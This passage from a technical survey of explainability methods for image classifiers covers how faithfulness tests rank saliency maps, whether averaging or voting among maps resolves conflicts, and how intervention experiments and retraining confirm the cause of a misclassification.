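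Klein and colleagues attribute much of the conflict to the mathematics of the tests. Region perturbation works in nearly the same way as occlusion, so it favours that method. Tests that remove a few pixels at a time rank occlusion near the bottom because its scores apply to whole patches. Tests that share a mechanism, such as deletion and insertion, tend to produce similar rankings. ROAD, designed to correct a flaw in deletion, produced rankings that were negatively correlated with deletion's. This could mean that ROAD fixed the flaw or that it introduced another.

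They recommend using many different tests and reporting both the average of the ranks and how much they vary. This prevents researchers from picking the one test that favours their method. But the average still depends on which tests are included, and five variants of deletion would outweigh one better-designed test.

Which of two conflicting explanations a test favors can depend on how it defines faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines criteria that rank the same pair of explanations differently. Two of them are sufficiency, which measures how far the output falls when only the highlighted features remain, and comprehensiveness, which measures how far it falls when those features are removed. Suppose a picture shows two feeders and gets a score of 1, made up of 0.8 for having at least one feeder and 0.2 for foliage. One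 explanation highlights the left feeder, and the other highlights the foliage.

| Highlighted region | Fall if only this region remains (lower is better) | Fall if this region disappears (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Left feeder | 0.2 | 0 |
| Foliage | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The left feeder ranks higher by the first criterion, and the foliage ranks higher by the second. Both results are correct, because the left feeder is almost enough to produce the score by itself but isn't necessary, while the foliage makes a small contribution that nothing else replaces.

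In tests on people, different measures can also conflict. In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), 166 people saw Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation or LIME maps of a ResNet-50's predictions. They estimated how accurate the network was on each of 12 classes and predicted which further pictures it would classify correctly. The three groups didn't differ significantly in trust or satisfaction. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 18.1 percentage points with Grad-CAM, 20.3 with guided backpropagation and 21.3 with LIME, so Grad-CAM helped most, but only slightly.

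On seven mathematical tests, however, guided backpropagation came first in four, including deletion and overlap with the object, while Grad-CAM did best on insertion. Guided backpropagation also failed the randomization tests of 2018, so a map can do well on deletion even when its method responds poorly to the network's weights. Better mathematical scores didn't reliably go with more accurate estimates either. Better deletion scores did for two of the three methods, but better insertion scores went with less accurate estimates for LIME. A mathematical test can't replace a test of whether people understand the network, and the reverse is also true, since people can make good use of a map that is only partly faithful.

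It is also unclear how well a ranking from one network applies to another. Klein and colleagues found that rankings typically generalised well across the architectures they tried, except for Grad-CAM-type methods and LRP. Nishankar and colleagues found much weaker agreement, with an average correlation of 0.35 between the pointing-game rankings on their eight networks, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Grad-CAM pointed inside the box for 98% of pictures on a ResNet-50 but only 55% on an EfficientViT-B2, which is lower than the rate for a randomly chosen point.

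The two studies may differ because Klein and colleagues compared rankings over many tests on only three kinds of image network, while this correlation comes from one test. Most methods scored above 0.9 on the ResNet-50, so small differences in score can change their order. Grad-CAM's score fell too far on EfficientViT to be explained this way. The drop is probably due to the network's form of attention, which mixes information from the whole picture into every position.

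Some tests don't distinguish between the methods. Nishankar and colleagues also used faithfulness correlation, which removes random sets of pixels and checks whether the network's output falls more when the removed pixels have higher scores. The methods' average results ranged only from −0.072 to 0.085, while results for individual pictures typically varied by about 0.23 around their average. A statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). The researchers used 20 random sets per picture instead of the usual 100 to save time, so a longer run might distinguish the methods better.

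Poolpol and colleagues examined how the result depends on the way patches are removed, using a transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". They painted patches black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which excludes the patches from the transformer's calculations. The table gives the area under the deletion curve (lower is better) for three explanation methods and a random order. Gradient attention rollout is a version of attention rollout that uses gradients to explain a particular class.

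| Order of removal | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, every method did about as well as a random order, with HiResCAM slightly worse. With attention masking, all three did clearly better than random. The researchers stress that the order of the top two methods changes between columns, but those differences are well within the margin of error. The stronger finding is that a poor way of removing patches can hide the difference between a useful map and a random one.

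They also found that part of Grad-CAM's lead came from explaining a particular class. When they averaged its maps over all three classes, its area with attention masking rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than the 0.413 for ordinary attention rollout, which has no access to the class. A comparison of rollout with normal Grad-CAM therefore reflects both the quality of the methods and a difference in what they explain. The network was only 57% accurate, and the study covers one medical task, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

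### Rejecting one explanation and choosing between two

A test can reject an explanation if every faithful explanation would pass it. For example, if randomising the final layer scrambles the predictions but leaves a map unchanged, the map can't explain why the network chose one class over another. An Integrated Gradients map is also certainly inaccurate if its scores add up to the wrong total.

Most other failures are ambiguous. A map that misses the object may be faithful to a network that used the background. A map that scores no better than a random one on a deletion test may be useless, but the MRI study shows that the fill can also cause this result. Before rejecting the map, an investigator should repeat the test with other fills, look for a second copy of the cue, and check that the test can distinguish at least one map from a random one on the same network.

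Choosing between two explanations is harder than testing one, because both can pass or both can fail. The investigator must check that both maps explain the same output and use the same unit, and must use a test that doesn't copy either method's mechanism. They must also decide whether the dispute is about what was sufficient for the prediction or what was necessary, since one explanation can do better on sufficiency and the other on necessity.

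A benchmark ranking can't replace a comparison on the misclassified picture itself. A method that beats another on 70% of pictures may still lose on that one. Fresz and colleagues propose using Krippendorff's alpha to measure how consistently a test ranks methods across pictures. Alpha is 1 if the ranking is identical on every picture and about 0 if the rankings are random. When alpha is low, the average ranking is a poor guide to which method does better on any one picture.

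For a single picture, the investigator can compare the two maps directly. In the example of the feeder and the bees, map A had a deletion area of 0.26 and map B 0.39 with a black fill. If A's area is also clearly smaller with a blurred fill and a generated one, there is good reason to believe the feeder affected the "hummingbird" prediction more than the bees did. If changing the fill reverses the order, the test is inconclusive. If the maps highlight two different feeders, each of which is enough for the prediction, they should score about the same, because neither map is wrong.

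## Does combining explanations resolve the conflict?

An investigator who can't tell which of two maps is right could merge them. Merged maps sometimes identify the influential parts of a picture slightly better than the best single map, but the published experiments don't test whether they reveal the cause of an error. An engineer could instead train the network so that explanation methods agree about it, but this changes the network, so the new version may not make the same error.

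### Averages and votes

The simplest way to combine maps is to scale them to the same range and average the scores for each region. A Borda count uses only the order of the regions. With four regions, the one an explanation ranks highest gets 3 points, and the others get 2, 1 and 0 in order. The region with the most points across all the explanations comes first. The table applies both rules to three explanations of the picture of bees on a feeder.

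| Region | Method A | Method B | Method C | Average | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 |
| Bees | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 2 + 3 + 3 = 8 |
| Foliage | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.16 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Sky | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0 |

The feeder has the highest average because method A scores it so highly, but the bees win the Borda count because two of the three methods rank them first. The suspected cause therefore depends on the rule for combining the maps and on which methods are included. If B and C are LIME and KernelSHAP, whose rankings Krishna and colleagues found to be very similar on photographs, including the second adds little evidence. Without it, the feeder and the bees tie with 5 points each.

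A combined score can also be hard to interpret because, as Sarpong and Commey stress, methods often compute different quantities. For the toy classifier's picture of a bird and a feeder, averaging the bird's plain gradient, occlusion score and Shapley value gives 0.42, which measures none of the three quantities.

Decker, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Better Explanations with Optimized Aggregation of Feature Attributions*, show when averaging helps. They use a measure called infidelity, which changes random parts of a picture and compares the fall in the class score with the fall that the map predicts. Infidelity is the average squared error of these predictions, so lower is better. For *k* maps with equal weights, their theorem becomes

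$$Q(\bar\phi)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_i Q(\phi^i)-\frac{1}{k}\sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[(I^\top\phi^i-I^\top\bar\phi)^2\big]$$

where Q is infidelity, φ̄ is the average map, and I^⊤φ is the fall that a map predicts for a change *I*. The last term measures how much the maps' predictions differ from each other. Suppose the score really falls by 4, and two maps predict 2 and 7. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, but their average prediction of 4.5 has an error of only 0.25, because one map was too low and the other too high. If the maps predict 6 and 8 instead, the average prediction is 7 and its squared error is 9. This is better than the second map's 16 but worse than the first map's 4. Averaging is thus never worse than a typical map in the set, but it can be worse than the best one.

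Decker and colleagues combined seven methods on five ImageNet networks, and the plain average had a higher infidelity than the best single method on every network, though sometimes only slightly. On DenseNet-121, the average scored 2.661 and SmoothGrad 2.604. When they chose separate weights for each picture to minimise infidelity on 50 random changes, the infidelity on new changes was 2.390, and these weights beat every single method on all five networks. But the weights come from observing how the network responds to altered pictures, so this testing resolves the conflict more than combining the explanations does. On the ROAD test, with 10% of the pixels removed, maps with these weights did worse than guided backpropagation alone, while weights that also rewarded stability did better.

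### Giving more weight to methods that agree

AGREE looks for agreement across many inputs instead of testing the network. Pirie, Wiratunga and colleagues (2023), in *AGREE*, describe each input, or case, by the ranks that a method gives its features. To compare methods A and B on one input, the program finds the inputs with the most similar ranks according to A, then checks whether those neighbours are also close according to B. A neighbour at distance *d* in B's ranks gets an alignment of

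$$1-\frac{d-d_{\min}}{d_{\max}-d_{\min}}$$

where d_min and d_max are the distances to the nearest and farthest cases. If these are 1 and 5, a neighbour at distance 2 gets 0.75. The program averages the alignments, with closer neighbours counting more. A method that aligns well with the others gets a higher weight when the program averages the ranks.

This measure can miss the conflict that matters for an error. Suppose that on every picture, one method swaps the ranks that another gives to the feeder and the bees. The distances between pictures would be the same for both methods, so the methods would align perfectly even though they suggest different causes.

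Pirie and colleagues tested AGREE on eight datasets of tables or text, and left images to future work. They used the combined ranks to weight the features in a separate program that predicts an input's label or value from similar examples. AGREE matched or beat plain rank averaging on seven datasets for explanations of single inputs, but brought no improvement for explanations of a whole model. Success on this test shows that the features are useful for prediction, but not that the original network used them.

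### Selecting methods before the vote

Xu, Anguita and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, studied voting among ten explanation methods: plain gradients, gradient times input, guided backpropagation, deconvnet, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, occlusion, feature ablation, GradientSHAP and a SHAP version of DeepLIFT. They used ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 on ImageNet and three medical image datasets (blood cells, skin lesions and breast ultrasound scans). They averaged the absolute pixel scores in each patch of 14 by 14 pixels and looked for the 20 most influential patches.

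Voting rules such as the Borda count have theoretical guarantees if the rankings are independent and scatter around a true ranking π* in a particular way:

$$P(\pi \mid \pi^*) \propto e^{-\gamma\, d(\pi,\pi^*)}$$

Here *d* is the distance between a method's ranking π and the true one, and γ controls how quickly the probability falls with distance. With γ at about 0.7, a ranking becomes half as likely for each extra unit of distance. Large mistakes are therefore rare, and a vote can cancel many of the small ones.

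The true ranking is unknown, so Xu and colleagues use the combined ranking in its place. They combine the top *n* explanations, measure how far each one is from the combined ranking, and use a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to check whether the distances follow the assumed pattern. They keep the smallest *n* that passes. They don't say how they choose the top explanations. If they used the explanations' scores after masking, part of any improvement would come from choosing good methods in advance.

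To evaluate the rankings, the researchers replaced the top patches with the dataset's average colour. The table shows the classification score after replacement and the consistency. The paper defines consistency as the percentage of predictions that change but marks lower values as better, so the figures are presumably the percentage that stayed the same. Lower is better in every column, and all results are for ResNet-18.

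| Explanation | ImageNet: score | ImageNet: consistency | Skin lesions: score | Skin lesions: consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Plain average | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Borda count, no selection | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Borda count after selection | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.55 |

Plain averaging did worse than the best single method throughout, much as in the experiments by Decker and colleagues. After selection, the Borda count beat the best single method on three of the four measures, and three other voting rules also beat its masking score, with values of 0.30 to 0.32 on ImageNet. Xu and colleagues write that selection consistently brings an improvement, but on ImageNet the selected vote had a worse consistency score than the best single method (0.37 against 0.34).

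The selection test can't detect an error that the methods share. If most of them rank the bees too high, the combined ranking will too, and the individual rankings may still scatter around it as the theory requires. The researchers also trained networks on separate parts of the data to make their explanations more independent, and found no meaningful difference in the results. But while this makes the networks independent, the explanation methods still share mechanisms.

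These results suggest that selected votes are somewhat better at finding patches that affect a prediction, but they are averages over whole datasets, not over misclassified pictures alone. Even a correct list of patches wouldn't show whether the feeder raised the wrong class's score or lowered the right one's.

### Training a network for agreement

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, add a term to the training loss that penalises disagreement between two explanations, A and B, of the same prediction:

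$$L=(1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{task}}-\lambda\big[\mu\, s(A,B)+(1-\mu)\,p(A,B)\big]$$

L_task is the usual loss for wrong predictions, *s* is the correlation between the two rankings, and *p* is the correlation between the scores themselves. A higher λ gives agreement more weight relative to accuracy, and μ sets the balance between the two correlations. The published formula has a plus sign before the correlations, but minimising it would reward disagreement, so the researchers presumably intended a minus sign.

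In one study, researchers trained small networks to make plain gradients agree with Integrated Gradients on three tabular datasets with six or seven features each. Other explanation methods also agreed more after this training. On the California Housing data, pairwise rank agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%. On the Electricity data, accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Giving agreement more weight in training generally lowered accuracy, though the networks still did better than linear models.

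The explanations might have agreed only because they had stopped carrying information, so the researchers tested this by adding random features that were useless for prediction. On the Electricity data, LIME put at least one of these among its top five for 11.8% of inputs with ordinary training and 9.1% with agreement training. This is reassuring, but it shows only that the explanations still usually ignore useless features, not that they rank the useful ones correctly.

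The networks also became more nearly linear. This is expected, because a linear function has the same slope everywhere, so its gradient at the input equals its average gradient along the path. In the toy classifier, plain gradients and Integrated Gradients disagree about the picture with both cues. A linear replacement, (2a + b)/3, gives that picture the same score of 1, and both methods now assign 2/3 to the bird and 1/3 to the feeder. But a feeder without a bird scores 0.5 in the original and only 0.33 in the replacement. If a rival class scores 0.4, only the original labels the feeder "hummingbird", so the two methods now agree about a classifier that doesn't make the error.

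Training for agreement may still be useful to someone building a new classifier who wants its explanations to depend less on the choice of method. No published work appears to have tested this loss on images. The closest recent work, *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (2026), trains networks on a 100-class version of ImageNet so that their heat maps stay stable when the image is flipped. It reports a large gain in stability with a small drop in accuracy, but stability under flipping is different from agreement between methods.

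### Agreement as evidence

The case for consensus is that a result produced by several techniques is less likely to be a quirk of one. *XALIGN* (2026) makes this argument for explanations of credit decisions, while noting that agreement doesn't prove an explanation correct. Suppose three methods each have a 70% chance of identifying the right one of two candidate causes, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right 78% of the time. If the methods always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 70%, no matter how many are combined. If each of the three is right only 40% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 35% of the time, which is worse than a single method.

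Some methods share mistakes. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that change the rules of the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, deconvnet and common versions of LRP. For all except DeepLIFT, the maps depended little on the weights of the later layers. With LRP rules that pass on only positive contributions, this happens because each layer mixes relevance without subtracting any. In an example with two positions, each layer might keep two thirds of the relevance at each position and move one third to the other. An explanation of "hummingbird" that starts as (1, 0) and one of "bee" that starts as (0, 1) would become (0.502, 0.498) and (0.498, 0.502) after five layers. The two maps would be almost identical, so they couldn't show why one class scored higher.

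Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, argue that several of these methods produce similar maps because they all filter out negative terms. They prove that in a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights, this filtering produces a map that approximates the input image. Such methods can therefore agree even when the network has learned nothing. Zheng and colleagues think the maps show which input information a trained network uses, but that still wouldn't make the methods' agreement independent evidence about a class. Neely (2021), in *Order in the Court*, also objects to judging a new method by its agreement with established ones, because no established method has been justified as the standard.

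A shared baseline can hide a real cause in the same way. Suppose a black tag and a feeder both raised the "hummingbird" score. Gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, all with black as the reference, might each give the feeder 5 and the tag 0. Occlusion with a white fill might give the feeder 3 and the tag 4. The feeder would then average 4.5 and the tag 1, so the tag would look minor even though the only method able to detect it ranked it first. Opposite signs can also hide a cause. *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?* (2024) notes that a mean can be zero even when every method gave the feature a non-zero score, as with 4 and −4. *Fusion-CAM* (2026), which itself combines heat maps, acknowledges that differences between them may be complementary cues worth keeping.

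*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* (Elangovan and Ting, 2026) gives an example of a conflict that averaging would hide. The study measured how much chest X-ray networks' heat maps from before further training overlapped with those from after it. With LayerCAM, InceptionV3 was more stable than DenseNet201 (0.777 versus 0.699), but with Grad-CAM++ it was less stable (0.643 versus 0.690). The averages, 0.71 for InceptionV3 and 0.69 for DenseNet201, would slightly favour InceptionV3 and hide this reversal.

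Explanations can also agree correctly on what a classifier uses and still be misread. *AGRI-Fidelity* (2026), a study of detecting poultry disease from sound recordings, warns that explanations may agree on a constant background artefact, making it look like a robust feature. That agreement could be the evidence someone needs to trace an error, because the classifier may really depend on the artefact, but it does not show that the artefact is a sign of disease.

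Agreement between methods is most informative when they work differently and use different baselines, for example Integrated Gradients with a black baseline and occlusion with a blurred fill. When one method disagrees with the rest, the investigator should check whether it could detect something the others couldn't before discounting its result.

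## How can the cause of an error be confirmed when explanations conflict?

If one explanation attributes a misclassification to the picture's background and another attributes it to the object, they imply different results when the background is replaced. An investigator can therefore treat each explanation as a hypothesis and test it by changing the image, the model or the training data. Such an intervention test can show whether a suspected cause affects the wrong prediction, though not whether every detail of a heat map is right.

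### Designing the test

A basic test has five steps:

1. State the rival causes as things that someone can change. "The classifier relied on the sky" is testable, but "the map is bright at the top" isn't.
2. Find a change for which the causes predict different results. Blurring the whole picture would weaken both the object and the background, so it couldn't separate them.
3. Apply the change to many images with the same error, chosen by a fixed rule before anyone sees the results.
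4. Make a control edit that disturbs the picture about as much but leaves the suspected causes in place.
5. Compare how often the wrong prediction survives the test edit and the control edit.

The table adapts these steps to different causes.

| Suspected cause | Change to make | Result that supports it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background cue | Replace the background and keep the object | The wrong class loses its lead | Another background of the same kind |
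| Similar classes | Exaggerate the detail that separates them | The true class wins | Exaggerate an irrelevant detail |
| Missing cue | Add the cue to the picture | The true class wins | Add a neutral patch of the same size |
| Wrong training labels | Correct the labels and retrain | The error becomes rarer | Retrain without the corrections |
| Damaged weights | Run an intact copy of the model | The error disappears | Reload the suspect model and run it again |
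| Badly prepared input | Undo the suspected step | The error disappears | Apply that step to good images, which should create the error |

Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, build the control into their measure of how much a model relies on a cue:

$$R = P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{misleading edit}) - P(\text{wrong answer} \mid \text{control edit})$$

Researchers tested vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. To measure how much the models relied on the surrounding scene, they erased an object from each picture, left the things that usually accompany it, and asked whether the object was there. As a control, they asked about an unrelated object that was also absent from the edited picture, so damage from the editing could affect both answers. If a model wrongly answers "yes" to 40% of the test questions and 10% of the control questions,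 its reliance is 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

Tests on 100 edited pictures predicted behaviour on real photographs fairly well. Across nine models that the researchers had not used to design the measure, reliance on pasted words had a rank correlation of 0.93 with how often handwritten stickers on real objects misled the model. The researchers also tried placebo edits on two models, and these shifted the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

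### An invented example: ships classified as planes

Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs of ships "plane". Grad-CAM highlights the open sky and water, which suggests that the classifier relies on the background. LIME highlights the long, pale hulls, which suggests that the ships resemble planes. An investigator makes four versions of each photograph by independently keeping or replacing the ship and the background. In the version that keeps both, the investigator still cuts out the ship and pastes it back so that all four versions have similar cut edges.

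The table shows how many of the 100 pictures still get the label "plane". All the numbers are invented.

| | Original background | Replaced background |
|---|---|---|
| Original ship | 90 | 20 |
| Replaced ship | 85 | 5 |

Cutting and pasting alone removed the "plane" label from 10 pictures, so comparisons should start from 90 rather than 100. Replacing the background reduced the number of pictures labeled "plane" by 70 when the original ship was present and by 80 when it wasn't. Replacing the ship reduced it by only 5 on the original background and by 15 on a new one. This is strong evidence that the background was the main cause.

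The ships may have contributed a little. The fall from 90 to 85 could easily be chance. Even if five pictures lost the label and none gained it, a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time if replacing the ship had no effect. The fall from 20 to 5 is too large to be chance, so LIME's map wasn't entirely wrong.

A picture that loses the label "plane" may not gain the label "ship". If only 30 of the pictures become "ship" on a new background, the classifier also has trouble recognising ships. The investigator would also have to replace the sky and the water separately to find out which of them mattered. The errors on the 20 ships that remained "plane" on a new background may have a different cause, which needs a separate test.

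### How edits can mislead

A replacement can add evidence as well as remove it. If the new background in the ship test were a harbour, it might cause the fall from 90 to 20 by raising the "ship" score, even if the sky had not contributed to the "plane" label. Using several backgrounds that are typical of neither class reduces this risk. A different photograph of open sky is a useful control, because the label should stay the same if sky is the cause.

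Generated replacements, like counterfactual images, can carry over the generator's biases. A generator might draw a plane in the sky where the ship was, and the count of 85 would not measure the background's effect. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes a real case in which an image generator changed faces from "young" to "old" and gave some women dark patches on the chin, because beards are correlated with age in pictures of men.

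Cues can also interact, so the ship test has four versions instead of two. The next table compares the invented result with two other possible results. The interaction column applies the earlier two-cue formula to these counts.

| Both kept | Background replaced | Ship replaced | Both replaced | Interaction | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 20 | 85 | 5 | −10 | Mostly the background |
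| 90 | 20 | 15 | 5 | 60 | The error usually needs both |
| 90 | 85 | 85 | 5 | −75 | Either is usually enough |

In the middle row, someone who tested only the background would conclude that it was the only cause. Replacing only one part at a time would lead someone to wrongly reject both causes in the last row.

### Checking against unedited photographs

In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations*, Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar (2021) found a conflict between a heat map and an intervention test. Their network detected objects in everyday photographs. For one picture of a tennis player, a gradient map gave little reason to think that the network used the player to detect the racket. But when they hid the player, the network missed the racket, and when they hid the racket instead, it still detected one.

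Across all photographs with both a racket and people, hiding the people changed the racket prediction 63% of the time. The researchers covered people with grey boxes and did not subtract the effect of a control edit, so the boxes may account for part of this figure. Unedited photographs avoid that problem, and in those the network detected 86.6% of rackets when people were present and 41.2% when they were not. Photographs without people may differ in other ways, such as how large the racket appears, but that can't explain the effect of hiding people in the same photograph. Because the two comparisons have different weaknesses, together they make a convincing case that the network partly relies on people to detect rackets.

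The program can repeat the test for every pair of labelled objects, so nobody has to suspect in advance that people are the cue. But it needs an outline of each object, so it can't find a cue that nobody has outlined.

An investigator who can't edit the images can still look for cases where the cue and the label disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. For images, the investigator would take pictures that don't show planes and compare how often the classifier outputs "plane" with and without open sky. If the rates were 15% with sky and 2% without, there would be good reason to suspect sky. *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test with edited examples. That limit is sensible because pictures with sky may also share a camera angle or a distance, which could explain the difference instead.

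In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) automated the whole cycle. Their agent, a language model with image tools, proposes a cue, edits or generates pictures to test it, and states a conclusion. It then generates new pictures with and without the cue and checks whether the classifier's scores differ as expected. If they don't, it revises the conclusion. In one run, the agent first concluded that a model gave higher scores to teddy bears in educational settings. Among the new pictures, those of a child interacting with a bear scored highest, so the agent tested that idea next. Most runs ended after two to four rounds.

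The researchers built 130 models with planted dependencies of 18 kinds, and the agent's conclusions became more accurate with repeated checking. However, a second program simply lowered the model's score whenever the chosen attribute was missing, which is a more clear-cut dependency than anything a network learns from data. The generated pictures with and without a cue can also differ in other ways, so they are a weaker control than two versions of the same photograph.

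### Querying the model repeatedly

A theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues limits what users can infer from complete and linear attributions. They propose testing the model directly instead, by running it on enough altered inputs to decide between two possible behaviours.

Suppose the question is whether a classifier responds to one pixel. Either the output stays constant when the pixel changes by up to δ, or it changes by at least ε somewhere in that range. The test draws *n* random values for the pixel, runs the classifier on each, and concludes that it responds if any of them changes the output. A classifier that ignores the pixel can never trigger a false alarm. The probability of detecting one that responds is at least

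$$1-\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

where *L* is the greatest rate at which the output can change with the pixel. This limit is essential. Without it, the output could change in a range so narrow that random values would almost always miss it.

With ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and L = 1, each run has a 40% chance of detecting the response, so five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed rises exponentially with the number of pixels that can change together. For 10 pixels, such as part of a watermark, the researchers calculate that a detection rate above 90% takes roughly 20,000 runs. This fits the one-pixel formula, since 0.4¹⁰ is about 0.0001. By the same reasoning, a classifier whose output can change ten times as fast would need about 10 billion times as many runs.

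The guarantee is therefore impractical to obtain for a whole photograph, and users seldom know *L* for a trained network. Bilodeau and colleagues call the method a first step and say it may be very inefficient for models with more structure. A practical test treats the entire background as one feature. With five replacements for the ship and five for the background, paired when both are replaced, the ship test would take only 1,600 runs. It would show what happens with those replacements but guarantee nothing about others.

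Repeated queries test only what the investigator chooses to measure. A classifier can respond to a watermark even if the watermark didn't cause the error, so a test for the cause should check whether the wrong class still scores highest after the watermark is removed.

### Changing concepts inside the network

Editing the network's activations avoids cut edges and implausible backgrounds. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use sparse autoencoders to find interpretable features in a vision model and then manipulate them to test hypotheses about its behaviour, without retraining it. To remove feature *k* from the activities *a*, one can subtract its share of the reconstruction:

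$$a' = a - u_k v_k$$

Here u_k is the strength of the feature and v_k is its direction. The remaining layers then compute new class scores from a′.

Suppose a classifier mistakes a ship for a plane, scoring "plane" 2 points above "ship". If removing an "open sky" feature puts "ship" ahead by 1 point, while removing an equally strong but unrelated feature still leaves "plane" ahead by 1.8, the sky feature probably supported the error. If removing almost any feature has the same effect as removing the sky feature, the removal itself may be disrupting the network.

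As with other concept methods, the name "open sky" is an interpretation. Editing the sky in the photograph as well would help check it.

In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) show why concept interventions need a control. They chose classes that a network often confused and built a simpler model that imitated its predictions using named concepts. From this model, they removed the concepts that most favoured wrong classes or counted against true ones, then trained the original network to match the altered model. In one example, the network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, apparently because of the flower's centre. After the intervention, the measured importance of a related visual concept fell from 0.11 to 0.05, and the network labelled the flower correctly.

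The researchers repeated the procedure with randomly chosen concepts. The table gives the accuracy gain in percentage points for a convolutional network and then a vision transformer.

| Images | Selected concepts | Random concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Flowers | 1.08 / 0.96 | 0.44 / 0.57 |
| Birds | 0.26 / 0.64 | 0.10 / 0.48 |
| Aircraft | 0.31 / 1.06 | 0.12 / 0.09 |

The selected concepts did better every time, with an average gain of 0.72 points. But random concepts gained 0.30 points on average, so about 40% of the improvement doesn't depend on finding the right concepts. Some of that 40% may come from the extra training. Without this control, someone could have taken the whole gain as evidence for the diagnosis.

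### Changing the training data

To confirm that wrong labels or a spurious cue in the training data caused an error, the investigator has to change the data and retrain. For tigers labelled "tiger cat", this means correcting the labels, training several networks from different random starting weights, and comparing them with several networks trained on the original labels. One network of each kind isn't enough, because even networks trained on the same data can make different errors.

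Plumb and colleagues address a spurious cue by changing how often it appears with the object. Suppose a training set has 90 pictures with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person and 90 with neither. A person is then a good clue to a racket. They add edited copies of the pictures until each group has 90, so that the presence of a person no longer helps predict a racket.

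The edits can create a new cue. If the program only hid people in pictures with rackets, every grey box would appear next to a racket, and the network could learn to use the boxes. The program is therefore designed to add equal numbers of edited pictures with and without rackets. The researchers test the network only on unedited photographs, so it can't score well by recognising the edits.

### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

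Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, repair networks with a method called counterfactual knowledge distillation, or CFKD:

1. An image generator changes each training picture until the network gives it a different label.
2. A teacher, either a person or another model, judges whether the true class has changed as well.
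3. If it hasn't, the program adds the new picture to the training data with its original label.
4. The network trains on the enlarged set.

If a network that should detect smiles relies on a copyright tag instead, the generator might make the tag bolder and leave the mouth unchanged. The teacher sees that the person still isn't smiling, and the network learns that a bold tag doesn't indicate a smile. Nobody has to identify the tag beforehand, but the teacher must be able to recognise the true class.

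The researchers measured accuracy separately for each of the four combinations of class and cue, then averaged the results. A network that uses only the cue gets two groups right and two wrong, so it averages 50%. The table compares CFKD with generic augmentation, which adds pictures altered by the same generator without targeting the network's weaknesses.

| Task | Cue | Before | Generic augmentation | CFKD |
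|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Brightness of the background | 51.1 | 54.9 | 94.5 |
| Smiling | Opacity of a copyright tag | 51.3 | 63.1 | 79.6 |
| Blond hair | Sex | 72.7 | 72.7 | 79.1 |
| Cancer in tissue | Hospital's colours | 55.3 | 55.3 | 78.7 |
| Stage of an ovarian follicle | Size of the follicle | 65.9 | 65.9 | 83.9 |

For smiling, generic augmentation alone produced about 40% of the gain, so a 10-point improvement there would not have confirmed anything about the tag. The researchers also tried a teacher that gave random answers, which reduced a network to guessing. This shows that wrong answers are harmful. The researchers take it as proof that the benefit comes from the teacher's knowledge, but generic augmentation is the fairer control because it doesn't deliberately add wrong labels.

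CFKD also improved networks whose training data had no planted correlation. Bender and colleagues infer that it must have corrected other, unknown cues. An investigator who suspected the tag could therefore see a real improvement that was unrelated to the tag.

Counterfactual images from before and after the repair give more specific evidence. In the published examples, the generator changed the background, the tag, the make-up or the size of the follicle to get a new label before the repair. Afterwards, it changed the square, the mouth, the hair colour or the cells that define the follicle's stage. These examples were selected, and a systematic test would count such changes over a random sample.

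A failed repair is weak evidence against a diagnosis. CFKD brought no improvement on the squares or the tissue images when the researchers replaced their image generator with an older one, ACE, even though both networks relied heavily on the planted cues.

### When repairs of a known cause fail

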